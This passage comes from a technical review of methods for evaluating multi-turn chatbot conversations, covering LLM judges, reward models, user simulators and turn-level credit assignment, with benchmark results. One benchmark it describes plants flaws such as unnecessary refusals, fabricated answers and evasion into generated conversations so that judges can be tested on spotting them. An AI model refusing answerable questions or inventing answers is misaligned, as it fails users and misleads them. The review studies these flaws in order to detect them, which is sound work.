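| GPT-4o, maxims | 49.8 | 50.9 | 69.9 | 62.2 |
| Jury of three GPT-4o prompts | 64.1 | 66.2 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (reward model) | 66.3 | 65.8 | 72.1 | 78.7 |
| QRM-27B (reward model) | 63.3 | 64.8 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
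| INF-ORM-70B (reward model) | 68.7 | 67.4 | 77.7 | 84.1 |
| Jury with INF-ORM | 67.0 | 68.7 | 83.1 | 84.2 |

The best reward model, INF-ORM, beat the plain GPT-4o judge by 13 points on HH-test and 9 on WildFeedback. Other judges with the plain prompt did at most slightly better than GPT-4o on HH-test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.3% and Qwen2.5-32B scored 54.8%. All these models date from 2024.

### Two chances to fail

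The comparison between judges and reward models isn't fair, because Ramnath and colleagues held judges to a stricter standard. A judge had to pick the better reply twice, once with the replies in each order, while a reward model scored each reply once and only had to give the better one the higher score. Random guessing would score 25% under the judges' rule and 50% under the reward models' rule, so a judge's 55.7% is well above chance.

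The researchers had good reason to penalise judges that change their verdict with the order. But a developer who wants to compare a judge with a reward model needs the same measure for both. When a judge's two verdicts conflict, exactly one of them is right, so a judge that saw each pair only once, in a random order, would be right about half the time on those pairs. Its expected accuracy is

accuracy from one order = share right in both orders + ½ × share with conflicting verdicts.

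On HH-test, the dialogue-act judge was right in both orders for 59.8% of pairs, wrong in both for 24.3%, and contradicted itself on the other 15.9%. Counting each contradiction as half right raises its score to about 67.8%, less than a point below INF-ORM. The next table shows scores for the other sets with the same correction.

| With half credit for conflicts (%) | HH-test | HH-train | Nectar | WildFeedback |
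|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, dialogue acts | 67.8 | 67.9 | 82.2 | 81.2 |
| Jury of two GPT-4o prompts | 67.2 | 68.3 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Jury of three GPT-4o prompts | 66.6 | 68.6 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 68.7 | 67.4 | 77.7 | 84.1 |

Most of the reward model's advantage disappears. It still leads the dialogue-act judge by about three points on WildFeedback but falls behind it on Nectar, where GPT-4's rankings may suit GPT-4o. The researchers don't report how often the plain judge's verdicts conflicted, so its scores can't be corrected in this way.

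Correcting the scores also removes most of the juries' advantage. A jury mainly turns conflicts into verdicts, which can't lower accuracy under the original rule because that rule already counts every conflict as a failure. On HH-test, the second and third prompts settled about 50 conflicts, but only about 20 of those verdicts were correct. That is no better than guessing, yet the reported accuracy rose from 59.8% to 64.1%. The extra prompts did better on the other sets. On WildFeedback, they were right about twice as often as they were wrong, and the jury's corrected score is two points above the single judge's.

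### Does accuracy fall as conversations get longer?

To test the effect of length, Ramnath and colleagues reported separate results for conversations with at least seven user messages. They excluded HH-test because it had too few of these conversations.

| Accuracy (%), at least 4 → at least 7 user messages | HH-train | Nectar | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 57.6 → 53.3 | 75.8 → 79.7 | 75.1 → 75.0 |
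| GPT-4o, dialogue acts | 60.2 → 58.8 | 76.9 → 79.1 | 72.7 → 72.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 65.8 → 65.7 | 72.1 → 70.7 | 78.7 → 78.8 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 67.4 → 66.1 | 77.7 → 77.6 | 84.1 → 84.3 |

As conversations got longer, the plain judge's accuracy fell on HH-train, rose on Nectar and didn't change on WildFeedback, which suggests that length isn't the main difficulty. The first two changes could be mostly chance, since only 548 HH-train conversations and 335 Nectar conversations had seven or more user messages. On HH-train, the plain judge scored about 57.9% on conversations with four to six user messages and 53.3% on longer ones, a gap of 4.6 points with a margin of error of about 4.3. WildFeedback has 1,867 of the longer conversations, which makes it the most precise of the three tests, and it shows no effect of length for any evaluator in the table.

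The plain judge scored 18 points higher on Nectar than on HH-train, although Nectar took many of its conversations from HH-RLHF. Length can't explain the gap, because the two sets have almost the same average length, but the labels and many of the replies differ, and either difference could explain it.

Disagreement among people probably explains much of the low scores on the HH sets. The ceiling for HH-RLHF data is somewhere between 63% and 76%, so INF-ORM's 68.7% may already be close to it. In some pairs, neither reply is better. In one, both replies answer the user's thanks with "You're welcome", one ending in an exclamation mark and the other in a full stop. The workers couldn't mark a tie, so the dataset records one as better, and an evaluator that picks the other is marked wrong.

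The experiment included no conversations with fewer than four user messages, so it can't show whether accuracy drops between the first message and the fourth. The researchers also excluded any WildFeedback conversation with a message of 300 words or more, so seven user messages and seven replies total fewer than 4,200 words. The results therefore don't rule out a decline in accuracy on conversations that run to dozens of turns or contain whole documents.

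### One flaw in a known place

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided doubtful labels by planting the flaws themselves. They gave GPT-5.5 reference material, such as a machine learning paper or a company's annual report, and had it write two conversations about it, one in which every reply is meant to be good and one with a single flaw in one reply.

| Planted flaw | What the assistant does | Pairs |
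|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Conflicts with something it said correctly earlier | 88 |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks a condition the user set earlier | 79 |
| Missing clarification | Guesses what an ambiguous question means instead of asking | 103 |
| Evasion | Talks around the question and leaves out the key details | 108 |
| Disorganised answer | Buries the answer among less important points | 30 |
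| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the material doesn't contain | 104 |
| Unnecessary refusal | Says the material has no answer when it does | 140 |

The two conversations differ in their questions and wording, so a judge can't find the flaw by looking for the one passage that changed. Both also contain a situation where the flaw could easily occur. If the flaw is a fabricated answer, for example, the user in each conversation asks about something the material doesn't cover, and the better assistant admits it doesn't know.

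The judge sees both conversations and names the better one, the turn where the other goes wrong, and which of seven types of flaw that turn contains. It gets credit only if all three answers are right, so it can't score well by picking the right conversation for the wrong reason. If the conversations had five turns, a judge guessing at random would get credit once in 70 attempts on average (1/2 × 1/5 × 1/7).

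### Results for 21 judges

Tang and colleagues gave every judge a rating and every pair of conversations a difficulty, using the Bradley–Terry model. A judge with rating r gets full credit on a pair with difficulty d with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r) / 400)).

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, at 1959, followed by GPT-5.5 at 1867. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b was last, at 762. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since the test.

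Judges found missing clarifications the hardest flaw to identify, with a median difficulty of 1525, and disorganised answers were next at 1475. Fabricated answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest, at 849. The formula gives a rough idea of how often each judge would succeed on a typical pair:

| Judge | Rating | Missing clarification | Fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | Over 99% |
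| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 867 | 2% | 53% |

A judge can check a fabricated answer against the source material. To notice that the assistant should have asked a clarifying question, the judge has to recognise that the user's question had more than one meaning, even though the assistant answered one of them confidently and correctly. Users' thumbs-ups also undervalue clarifying questions, so a chatbot trained on judge scores or thumbs-ups may learn to guess what the user meant instead of asking.

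The low rating of gpt-oss-120b also matters for WildReward, because Peng and colleagues used this model to label their training data. Reading a user's complaint is easier than finding a flaw without one. But when the user's message was unclear, the labeling instructions let the model judge the reply directly, which is closer to the task it did badly on here.

Weaker judges tended to call every flaw an evasion, and the weakest overused that label by 42 percentage points. The ranking of the judges hardly changed when the researchers stopped requiring the right type of flaw. The old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.97.

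Better prompts didn't help Claude Opus 4.7 much. It ranked eleventh, below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Tang and colleagues studied its mistakes and wrote four new prompts to prevent them. None of the prompts brought it up to the level of Sonnet 4.6 or its own predecessor, Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute this to Opus 4.7 setting its own reasoning length and often stopping too soon. It wrote an average of 549 tokens per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Long reasoning doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since several judges with middling ratings wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens.

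### What planted flaws leave out

The main advantage of planted flaws is that researchers know the right answer before any judge sees the conversation. With users' votes and complaints, they never have that certainty. Developers can also see which kinds of flaw a judge misses and generate new conversations if the old ones leak into training data.

Planting exactly one flaw in an answer is difficult. Tang and colleagues generated 1,200 pairs and kept 652. Automatic checks removed 379 that were inconsistent, had the wrong flaw or made claims that the material didn't support. Disorganised answers were the hardest to produce, and only 30 of 174 survived. The researchers then read 120 of the remaining pairs and found 17 (14%) with a wrong or ambiguous label. Most of these were among the pairs that judges found hardest, so the researchers also dropped the hardest 5%.

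The benchmark excludes another 118 pairs on which all 21 judges were right or all were wrong, because such pairs don't help to rank judges. The exclusion makes it unsuitable for measuring how often a judge errs.

GPT-5.5 had an advantage as a judge because it had written the conversations. On a smaller set written by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order.

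The task is also easier than ordinary judging in one respect, because the prompt specifies that the worse conversation has exactly one flawed reply. A deployed evaluator has to decide whether anything is wrong, and a real conversation can have several flaws or none. In a separate experiment on 100 pairs, judges scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations over four points higher than the flawed ones, while the three weakest judges scored them less than one point higher.

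The biggest loss in the simulated conversations is the user's reaction, because the instructions for generating the flawed ones forbid the simulated user to name the flaw. In a real log, a user whose condition the chatbot had forgotten might well say so, and a developer could use that message to find the flaw. The benchmark can show whether a judge finds flaws that the benchmark's designers consider important, but not whether those flaws would bother chatbot users.

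### When judges agree with one another

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on much longer conversations in Chinese, with 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions in the second turn that there is cat hair all over the couch. After more than 40 turns about skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats. A good reply must leave out lilies and any other flowers that are dangerous to cats.

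The researchers broke each of the 209 tasks into separate requirements. A program checked the requirements in one of the six kinds of task, and three LLM judges (GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro) checked the rest. The best chatbot, GPT-5.5, met 77.2% of the requirements, weighted by importance, but only 41.1% of its replies met all of them. A chatbot can therefore have a fairly high overall score even when most of its replies miss at least one requirement.

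The judges agreed on 94.1% of their 77,481 decisions, with a kappa of 0.835, compared with 0.46 among the five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' tests. Agreement was probably higher because the questions were so narrow. Each judge received one requirement at a time, with notes on borderline cases, and only had to decide whether the reply met it. It is easier to agree on whether a list of flowers includes tulips than on which of two lists is better.

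This agreement shows that choosing a different judge would hardly have changed the chatbots' ranking, but the judges could all have made the same mistakes. Ye and colleagues had people spot-check failures while choosing the tasks, but they don't report how often the judges' decisions matched a person's. There were also no real users who could disagree with the judges, because the researchers wrote or generated all the conversations.

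Suppose three judges check whether a cover letter stays within 150 words and doesn't mention salary. They will probably agree every time. The applicant may still throw the letter away because it sounds nothing like them, and the judges' agreement wouldn't show that.

The judges' standards also differed more than their high agreement suggests. Qwen 3.6 gave the chatbots an average score of 63.8%, compared with 59.0% from GPT-5.2. The gap was almost ten points on tasks where the chatbot should not have acted because a necessary condition hadn't been met. A developer who sets a minimum score for release would therefore get different results from different judges.

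*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) compared a judge with people on a long conversation. Thirty-eight people rated replies in a 23-turn negotiation exercise, where each turn had one reply by a human scriptwriter and one by a version of Llama 3. Ratings of the scriptwriter's replies rose over the conversation and ratings of Llama's fell. The gap in overall quality widened by about 0.03 points per turn on a five-point scale, or roughly 0.6 points from start to finish. Each person rated only the first or the second half, so some of this change could reflect differences between the two groups.

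Lu and colleagues report strong agreement between Gemini 2.0 Flash and the human raters. This is encouraging, but the test was undemanding. Llama's reply won a majority in only three of the 23 turns, so a judge that always preferred the scriptwriter's reply would have matched the majority in the other 20 (87%) without following the conversation.

### What could make a long conversation hard to judge

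Many failures in long conversations are unrelated to length. Ye and colleagues had an LLM label 1,875 real conversations with a Chinese chatbot, drawn from a pool of likely failures and each containing at least four user messages. The LLM found a serious problem in 1,354 of them. Of these problems, 47.5% involved losing track of the conversation, such as forgetting a condition or misreading what "it" referred to. Most of the rest were problems that can occur in a first reply, such as invented facts and failed tools.

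Researchers have proposed four ways that conversation length could reduce accuracy. The evidence for each is mostly about chatbots writing the next reply, with much less about evaluators judging it.

**Forgotten instructions.** A user may say in the first message not to mention salary, then ask for a follow-up email ten turns later without repeating the instruction. An evaluator that concentrates on the latest request could approve an email that mentions salary. Ye and colleagues found that chatbots remember early details better when earlier replies have repeated them. On tasks that depend on an early detail, such as a passing remark about a cat, 17 chatbots scored 44.3% on average when they had written all the earlier replies themselves, 53.4% when GPT-5.5 had written them, and 41.2% when given only the user's messages. GPT-5.5's replies tended to turn the remark about the cat into an explicit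 rule about safe plants. The same repetition might help an evaluator, but nobody has tested this. In Tang and colleagues' results, forgotten instructions were among neither the hardest nor the easiest flaws for judges.

To notice a contradiction between distant turns, an evaluator has to compare two replies that may each look fine alone. Weak judges often mistook contradictions for evasion. In two of their prompts for Opus 4.7, Tang and colleagues remind the model that a contradiction counts even when it concerns a side issue, which suggests that it had been overlooking such cases. Only contradictions and forgotten instructions always require comparing turns, and together they make up 167 of the 652 pairs. A judge could therefore do well on most of the benchmark by checking each exchange separately against the material.

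Chatbots' own outdated replies can also mislead them. In another of Ye and colleagues' tasks, the user changes a monthly price from 99 to 79, then to 129, and finally back to 99. Chatbots scored 61.3% on tasks of this kind with their earlier replies in the context and 75.1% without them. An evaluator normally reads the whole conversation, including the outdated prices, so it could make the same mistake and approve a reply that quotes 129.

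**Shifting goals.** Ramnath and colleagues report that users changed their dialogue act from one message to the next about 73% of the time, averaged across the four datasets. The figure was 56% in WildFeedback, the only one built from ordinary chatbot use. A new dialogue act is a much smaller change than a new goal. A user who asks a question and then writes "thanks, and what about the forms?" has changed acts while pursuing the same task. When the researchers counted only changes in the broad kind of act, such as from working on the task to social niceties, the figure fell to between 14% and 34%.

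Some of the changes may also be labelling errors. GPT-4o assigned the acts, and when it labelled the same conversations again, it changed its label for 25% to 29% of user messages. Frequent changes don't seem to make replies harder to judge. Users changed acts about as often in Nectar as in HH-train (76% and 79%), yet the plain judge was far more accurate on Nectar.

Every model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and longer conversations take more memory to process. Some of Ramnath and colleagues' longest conversations exhausted the memory of the graphics processors that ran Qwen and the reward models. The researchers counted these cases as wrong answers, so a few of the recorded errors reflect the hardware rather than the evaluator's judgment. Larger machines would fix that problem, but they wouldn't help an evaluator that can read the whole conversation yet overlooks a detail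 in the middle. The published tests can't separate that failure from the others, because none of them compares evaluators' performance on the same replies with a shorter and a longer history.

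## Should an evaluator score one reply or the whole conversation?

Most of the evaluators described so far score a single reply in its context. Users care more about how the whole conversation turns out, and a reply that looks poor on its own can make the rest of the conversation shorter and better. A developer therefore has to decide whether an evaluator should score replies or whole conversations before asking how accurate it is.

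### Three units of judgement

An evaluator can score only the last reply, score every turn separately, or give one score to the whole conversation. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter but doesn't say that it must be at most 150 words and leave out salary. Chatbot A writes a letter at once, and the user has to ask for a shorter one and then ask it to remove the mention of salary. Chatbot B first asks how long the letter should be and whether to leave anything out. Both end with the same good letter. The scores, out of 10, are invented.

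| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Long letter: 6 | Clarifying question: 2 |
| Second reply | Shorter letter, mentions salary: 7 | Good letter: 9 |
| Third reply | Good letter: 9 | – |
| Score for the last reply | 9 | 9 |
| Average over the turns | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Score for the whole conversation | 6 | 9 |

The chatbots tie if only the last reply is scored. Averaging the scores of all the replies favours A, because B's question contains no letter. Adding the scores up would favour A even more, because A would get credit for needing an extra turn. Only the score for the whole conversation reflects the two corrections that B saved the user.

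A single score for the conversation doesn't show which reply went wrong, though, and it depends on what counts as success. In customer-service tests, a program can check whether the chatbot left the right entries in a database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in one such test, τ-bench. Of the conversations that failed the program's check, the participants judged 70.6% successful. Of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

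### The replay problem

Scoring whole conversations is especially hard when the data is a log. Suppose a developer wants to test a new chatbot on the familiar log in which the user asked for 150 words and no salary, then complained about the first letter:

1. The developer replaces the first letter with the new chatbot's, which has 140 words and doesn't mention salary.
2. The complaint no longer fits. The user would have written something else, or nothing.
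3. If the developer keeps the complaint anyway, the new chatbot may apologise for a mistake it didn't make, or shorten a letter that was already short enough.
4. The evaluator then scores a reply to a message that no user would have sent, and every later message in the log has the same problem.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, express this in the language of reinforcement learning by treating the user as the conversation's transition function. The user's next message follows a probability distribution,

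P(next message | conversation so far, chatbot's reply).

A log contains one draw from this distribution, for the reply that the chatbot actually gave. It contains none for any other reply.

Developers have four ways round the problem, and each relies on a different assumption.

| Method | User's messages | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Score only the next reply | Real | The reply's effect on later turns doesn't matter |
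| Regenerate the assistant's side | Real, but written in answer to other replies | The user would have written the same messages anyway |
| Simulate the user | Written by a language model | The simulator reacts as users do |
| Run a live trial | Real | The participants and tasks resemble ordinary use |

### Keeping the logged messages

Scoring only the next reply takes the fewest resources of any option that keeps the context intact. In WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 WildChat conversations, the chatbot receives each conversation up to the user's final message and writes one reply, which LLM judges score against a checklist averaging 11.4 items. PersTurnBench, the benchmark built on the Chinese collection of rated conversations, also scores replies to replayed conversations.

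If the evaluator scores only one reply, no later user messages follow that might not fit what the chatbot said. But the chatbot continues a conversation that contains another model's replies, and these can raise its score, as GPT-5.5's replies did in Ye and colleagues' tests. If the test starts at the fifth turn, the chatbot also gets no credit for a good question it would have asked in the first.

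Regenerating the assistant's side means the chatbot continues from its own earlier replies. This is safest when the user's messages don't depend on what the chatbot wrote. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 350 WildChat and ShareLM conversations of five to ten turns. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that make sense alone, 30.5% as concrete feedback on an earlier turn, and 33.1% as referring back without such feedback.

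Nearly two-thirds of the later messages respond to something earlier. Some would still make sense after a different reply, such as a follow-up question about a passage the user had pasted in. Others depend on what the original chatbot said. For example, one user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working", which wouldn't make sense if a new chatbot had given references that all work, or none.

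MT-Bench avoids the mismatch with second questions written to fit almost any first answer. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises such pre-written messages for producing unnatural, shallow conversations.

The choice between logged and regenerated replies can change a result. Huang and colleagues compared chatbots that saw the full history with chatbots that saw only the user's messages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better with the full history when it contained the logged replies, but worse when it contained replies they had regenerated themselves. This may be because these small models wrote poor replies, or because the user's messages refer to the logged replies, which makes a history of regenerated ones less useful.

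### How far simulated users differ from real ones

A simulated user can respond to whatever the chatbot writes, so its messages always fit the conversation. The simulator is usually a general language model instructed to play a user with a particular goal.

Zhou and colleagues tested 31 user simulators on the same 165 τ-bench tasks as their human participants, with GPT-5.2 as the customer-service agent throughout. They combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100 of how closely the simulators matched people. Four measures compare behaviour (style, information sharing, clarification and reactions to problems), one compares the agent's success rate, and one compares users' ratings afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

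The simulators were too easy to deal with. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49.0% were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to supply details before the agent asked and complained less when things went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-5.1 also rated the experience too highly, overrating how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, though it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

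The gap extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing and found large differences. A combination of two simulators with complementary habits came closer to real users than either did alone. *SimulatorArena* is more favourable, concluding that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluation.

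Suh and colleagues judged user simulators by the chatbots trained with them. They trained copies of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in conversation with different simulators, while LLM judges scored each whole conversation. One simulator was a general model playing a user, and another was the same model further trained on real users' messages from WildChat. The table shows the judges' average scores, out of 100, for two of the trained chatbots.

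| Simulator used in the test | Chatbot trained with role-play | Chatbot trained with the WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat simulator | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The chatbots look equally good when tested with the role-playing simulator, but they are almost ten points apart when tested with the simulator trained on real messages. A developer who tests a chatbot only with the simulator used to train it could easily miss such a weakness.

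Suh and colleagues wanted to simulate ordinary chatbot users, whom WildChat contains, while Zhou and colleagues needed customers who could follow detailed instructions about a booking, which small specialised models do poorly. This difference explains the apparent conflict between Suh and colleagues' result and Zhou and colleagues' index, on which UserLM-8B, a simulator trained on WildChat's users, scored only 62.0. Training on real messages helps when they come from the kind of conversation being simulated.

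### What a live trial measures

Suh and colleagues then ran a live trial in which 283 people each worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement for at least five turns. The chatbot trained with role-play won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained original, which is no detectable improvement. The chatbot trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%).

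WildBench had ranked the chatbots in the same order, with win rates against the original of 55.4% and 68.4%. That supports scoring the next reply as a low-effort way to rank chatbots, although the tasks differed and WildBench's gaps were larger.

Even this trial didn't compare whole conversations. At each turn, participants saw two replies and picked one, and both chatbots then continued from the chosen reply. This gives both chatbots the same context, unlike in Arena's conversations, but it also means that a rejected reply has no effect on the rest of the conversation. If one chatbot asks a clarifying question and the user picks the other's finished letter, the user never answers the question, so the trial can't measure how many corrections it would have saved. To measure that, a developer would have to assign each person to one chatbot for the whole task and compare the outcomes.

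### MUSIC: contrasts over several turns

The preference datasets usually used to train reward models consist mostly of single-turn pairs. In longer pairs, the two conversations normally differ only in the last reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MUSIC* that such pairs teach a reward model too little about the quality of a whole conversation.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why. Imagine that a reward model's score is the sum of h, for the conversation up to the last message, and q, for the last reply. If two conversations share the same history, the difference between their scores is

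(h + q₁) − (h + q₂) = q₁ − q₂.

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of one score for the history and another for the latest reply. When two replies to the same history are compared, the history's score cancels. The model could give a contradiction in the second turn a high score or a low one, and the training loss would be the same. Real reward models don't divide their scores so neatly, but these pairs still never include a comparison between a good history and a bad one.

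MUSIC, short for Multi-Step Instruction Contrast, generates pairs that differ over several turns:

1. It takes a conversation from an existing preference dataset and cuts it off after a randomly chosen turn.
2. It makes two copies. In each, Gemini 1.5 Pro plays the user and writes the next message.
3. In the better copy, Gemini 1.5 Pro also plays the assistant and answers normally.
4. In the worse copy, it first changes the user's request into a related but different one, then writes a good answer to the changed request. Only the answer stays in the conversation.
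5. The process repeats for up to five turns, and the two finished conversations become a preference pair.

For example, if the simulated user asks for a cover letter, the changed request might be for a thank-you email after an interview. The worse copy would then contain a well-written email instead of a cover letter. The replay problem doesn't arise, because the simulated user in each copy responds to that copy's replies.

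Li and colleagues trained the MUSIC reward model from Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 31,000 of these pairs plus 73,000 from a Skywork preference dataset, and trained a baseline on the Skywork pairs alone. They then used each reward model to choose a chatbot's reply from two, four or eight candidates at every turn of three-turn conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user, then judged which finished conversation was better. It chose the conversations guided by the MUSIC model more often, and the margin generally grew with the number of candidates.

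The MUSIC model's average on RewardBench also rose slightly, from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions (78.6% to 82.5%), while the score for ordinary chat hardly changed (91.9% to 91.6%). The extra data evidently did no harm on short conversations.

The evidence about long conversations is weaker. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the new training pairs, simulated the user in the test and chose the winners, and no person checked its verdicts. The MUSIC model may therefore have learned what makes a good conversation, or only how to match Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts. Li and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on language models and suggest human evaluation as future work.

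The experiment also lacks a control in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 31,000 extra pairs that differed only in the last reply, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from the contrasts over several turns or simply from the extra data. The improvement in single-turn reasoning suggests that the extra data had some general benefit.

The test barely used the skill MUSIC is meant to teach, either. At every turn, the reward model chose between candidate replies with the same history, so any score it gave to that history cancelled out. A direct test would have the model choose between two finished conversations and compare its choices with people's. The flaws in the training pairs are also easy to find one turn at a time, since each bad reply answers the wrong request. These pairs can train a reward model to count bad replies, but not necessarily to detect when two plausible replies contradict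 each other.

### MTDEval: five judges in one model

Another way to train a whole-conversation evaluator is to have it copy the verdicts of several LLM judges. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash compare Chinese conversations in pairs. Each judge chose a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on ten qualities such as accuracy, relevance and creativity. The resulting dataset has about 11,000 conversations.

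The researchers used it to train MTDEval, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a conversation once and gives it a score. For conversations A and B with scores f(A) and f(B), the model's probability that B is better is

P = Φ((f(B) − f(A)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the uncertainty in each score. This works much like the Bradley–Terry formula, with a bell curve in place of the sigmoid.

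Training also estimates how reliable each judge is. Suppose MTDEval gives conversations A and B equal chances of being better. A judge that is right 90% of the time picks B, and one that is right 60% of the time picks A. If B is really better, the chance of these two verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If A is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A simple vote would be a tie, but once the judges' reliability is taken into account, the probability that B is better is 0.36 / 0.42, or 86%.

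This calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, the best judges agreed with one another more than with people. If all five judges overrate long conversations, the method will treat their agreement as a sign of reliability, because no human label in the training data contradicts them.

Tang and colleagues tested MTDEval against human labels. The table shows how often each evaluator picked the conversation that people preferred, excluding ties. The large judges are four of the five that labelled the training data, and ArmoRM is the same size as MTDEval.

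| Test set | MTDEval | Best large judge | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| xDial-IEval | 86.1% | 90.1% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 91.9% | 91.9% | 80.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 81.3% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| Daily-MTD | 81.9% | 80.7% | 76.4% |

A small model can therefore match its teachers at choosing between conversations, at a much lower cost. It was less successful at rating a single conversation, which developers need to do to find failures in a log. On MT-Bench, its ratings correlated at 0.59 with people's, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o.

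These tests also provide little evidence about long conversations, since the conversations from MT-Bench and Arena are so short. The researchers' own test set, Daily-MTD, has conversations of two to ten turns between students and chatbots, but the labels came from five researchers, not the students.

### Dividing the credit

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies earned it. If a chatbot asks a useful question, writes a bad letter and then fixes it, ordinary training on the final result rewards all three replies equally. Working out how much each reply contributed is called credit assignment.

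Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, estimate the contributions from final outcomes alone. Their method, ITPO, trains a second language model alongside the chatbot and compares it with a frozen reference model. The implicit reward for turn k is

Rₖ = β × Σ log [P(token, second model) / P(token, reference model)],

summed over the tokens in that turn's reply, where β is a constant. Training adjusts the second model until the total over all turns predicts whether the conversation succeeded. Replies typical of successful conversations become more probable under it and so get higher rewards.

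These rewards vary in scale during training, so a normalised version uses them only to divide up the final outcome. Turn k's share is

wₖ = exp(Rₖ / η) / Σ exp(Rⱼ / η), summed over all turns j.

With η = 1 and implicit rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the conversation's outcome is 0.8, the turns receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A very small η assigns nearly all of the outcome to one turn, and a very large η divides it equally.

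The researchers tested ITPO on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical consultations, with a language model playing the user. With one common training algorithm, tutoring accuracy was 32.5% using normalised ITPO and 29.1% when every turn received the same reward. The 34% improvement they report for this case is in a score that also penalises length, and more than half of that gain came from shorter replies.

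To check whether the shares made sense, three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. Normalised ITPO matched 48 of these 64 choices, while guessing would match about 16. Gemini 3.0 Pro, used as a judge, matched 58. A strong judge can therefore identify good and bad turns more accurately than ITPO, but calling one throughout training would be slow and expensive.

### Credit from the user's next message

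ITPO has to infer the value of a turn from the final result, whereas the user's next message often gives an immediate clue. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use it in a method called Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment, or FACA. It treats everything the chatbot does between two user messages as one segment and labels the user's next move:

| User's next move | Label |
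|---|---|
| Confirms, ends the conversation successfully, or supplies information the chatbot asked for | +1 |
| Gives a vague answer | 0 |
| Asks for clarification, challenges the solution, or changes the goal | −1 |

These labels solve the problem with the clarifying question. A judge scoring the question by itself may give it a 2, but if the user answers it, FACA counts it as progress. The labels can also be unfair. When a user changes their mind, the previous segment gets a −1 even if the chatbot did nothing wrong.

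During training, the chatbot attempts each task several times, and FACA compares the labels at the same point in each attempt. Suppose four attempts get +1, +1, +1 and −1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Subtracting the mean from each label and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. FACA multiplies these values by 0.5 and adds them to the credit from the final outcome, which remains the main reward.

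Across nine sets of τ-bench tasks, FACA raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from the two telecom sets, where success rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. Its average gain on the other seven sets was only about 0.4 points. In the telecom tasks, users change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so the next message often shows whether the last instruction worked, whereas a user booking a flight may not notice an error until much later.

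The researchers also checked whether the content of the reactions mattered. In single training runs with the smaller model, FACA reached 39.4%, compared with 34.7% using outcomes alone. Attaching each reaction to the wrong segment gave 33.9%, and randomising the labels gave 32.7%. The benefit therefore depended on matching each reaction to what had just happened.

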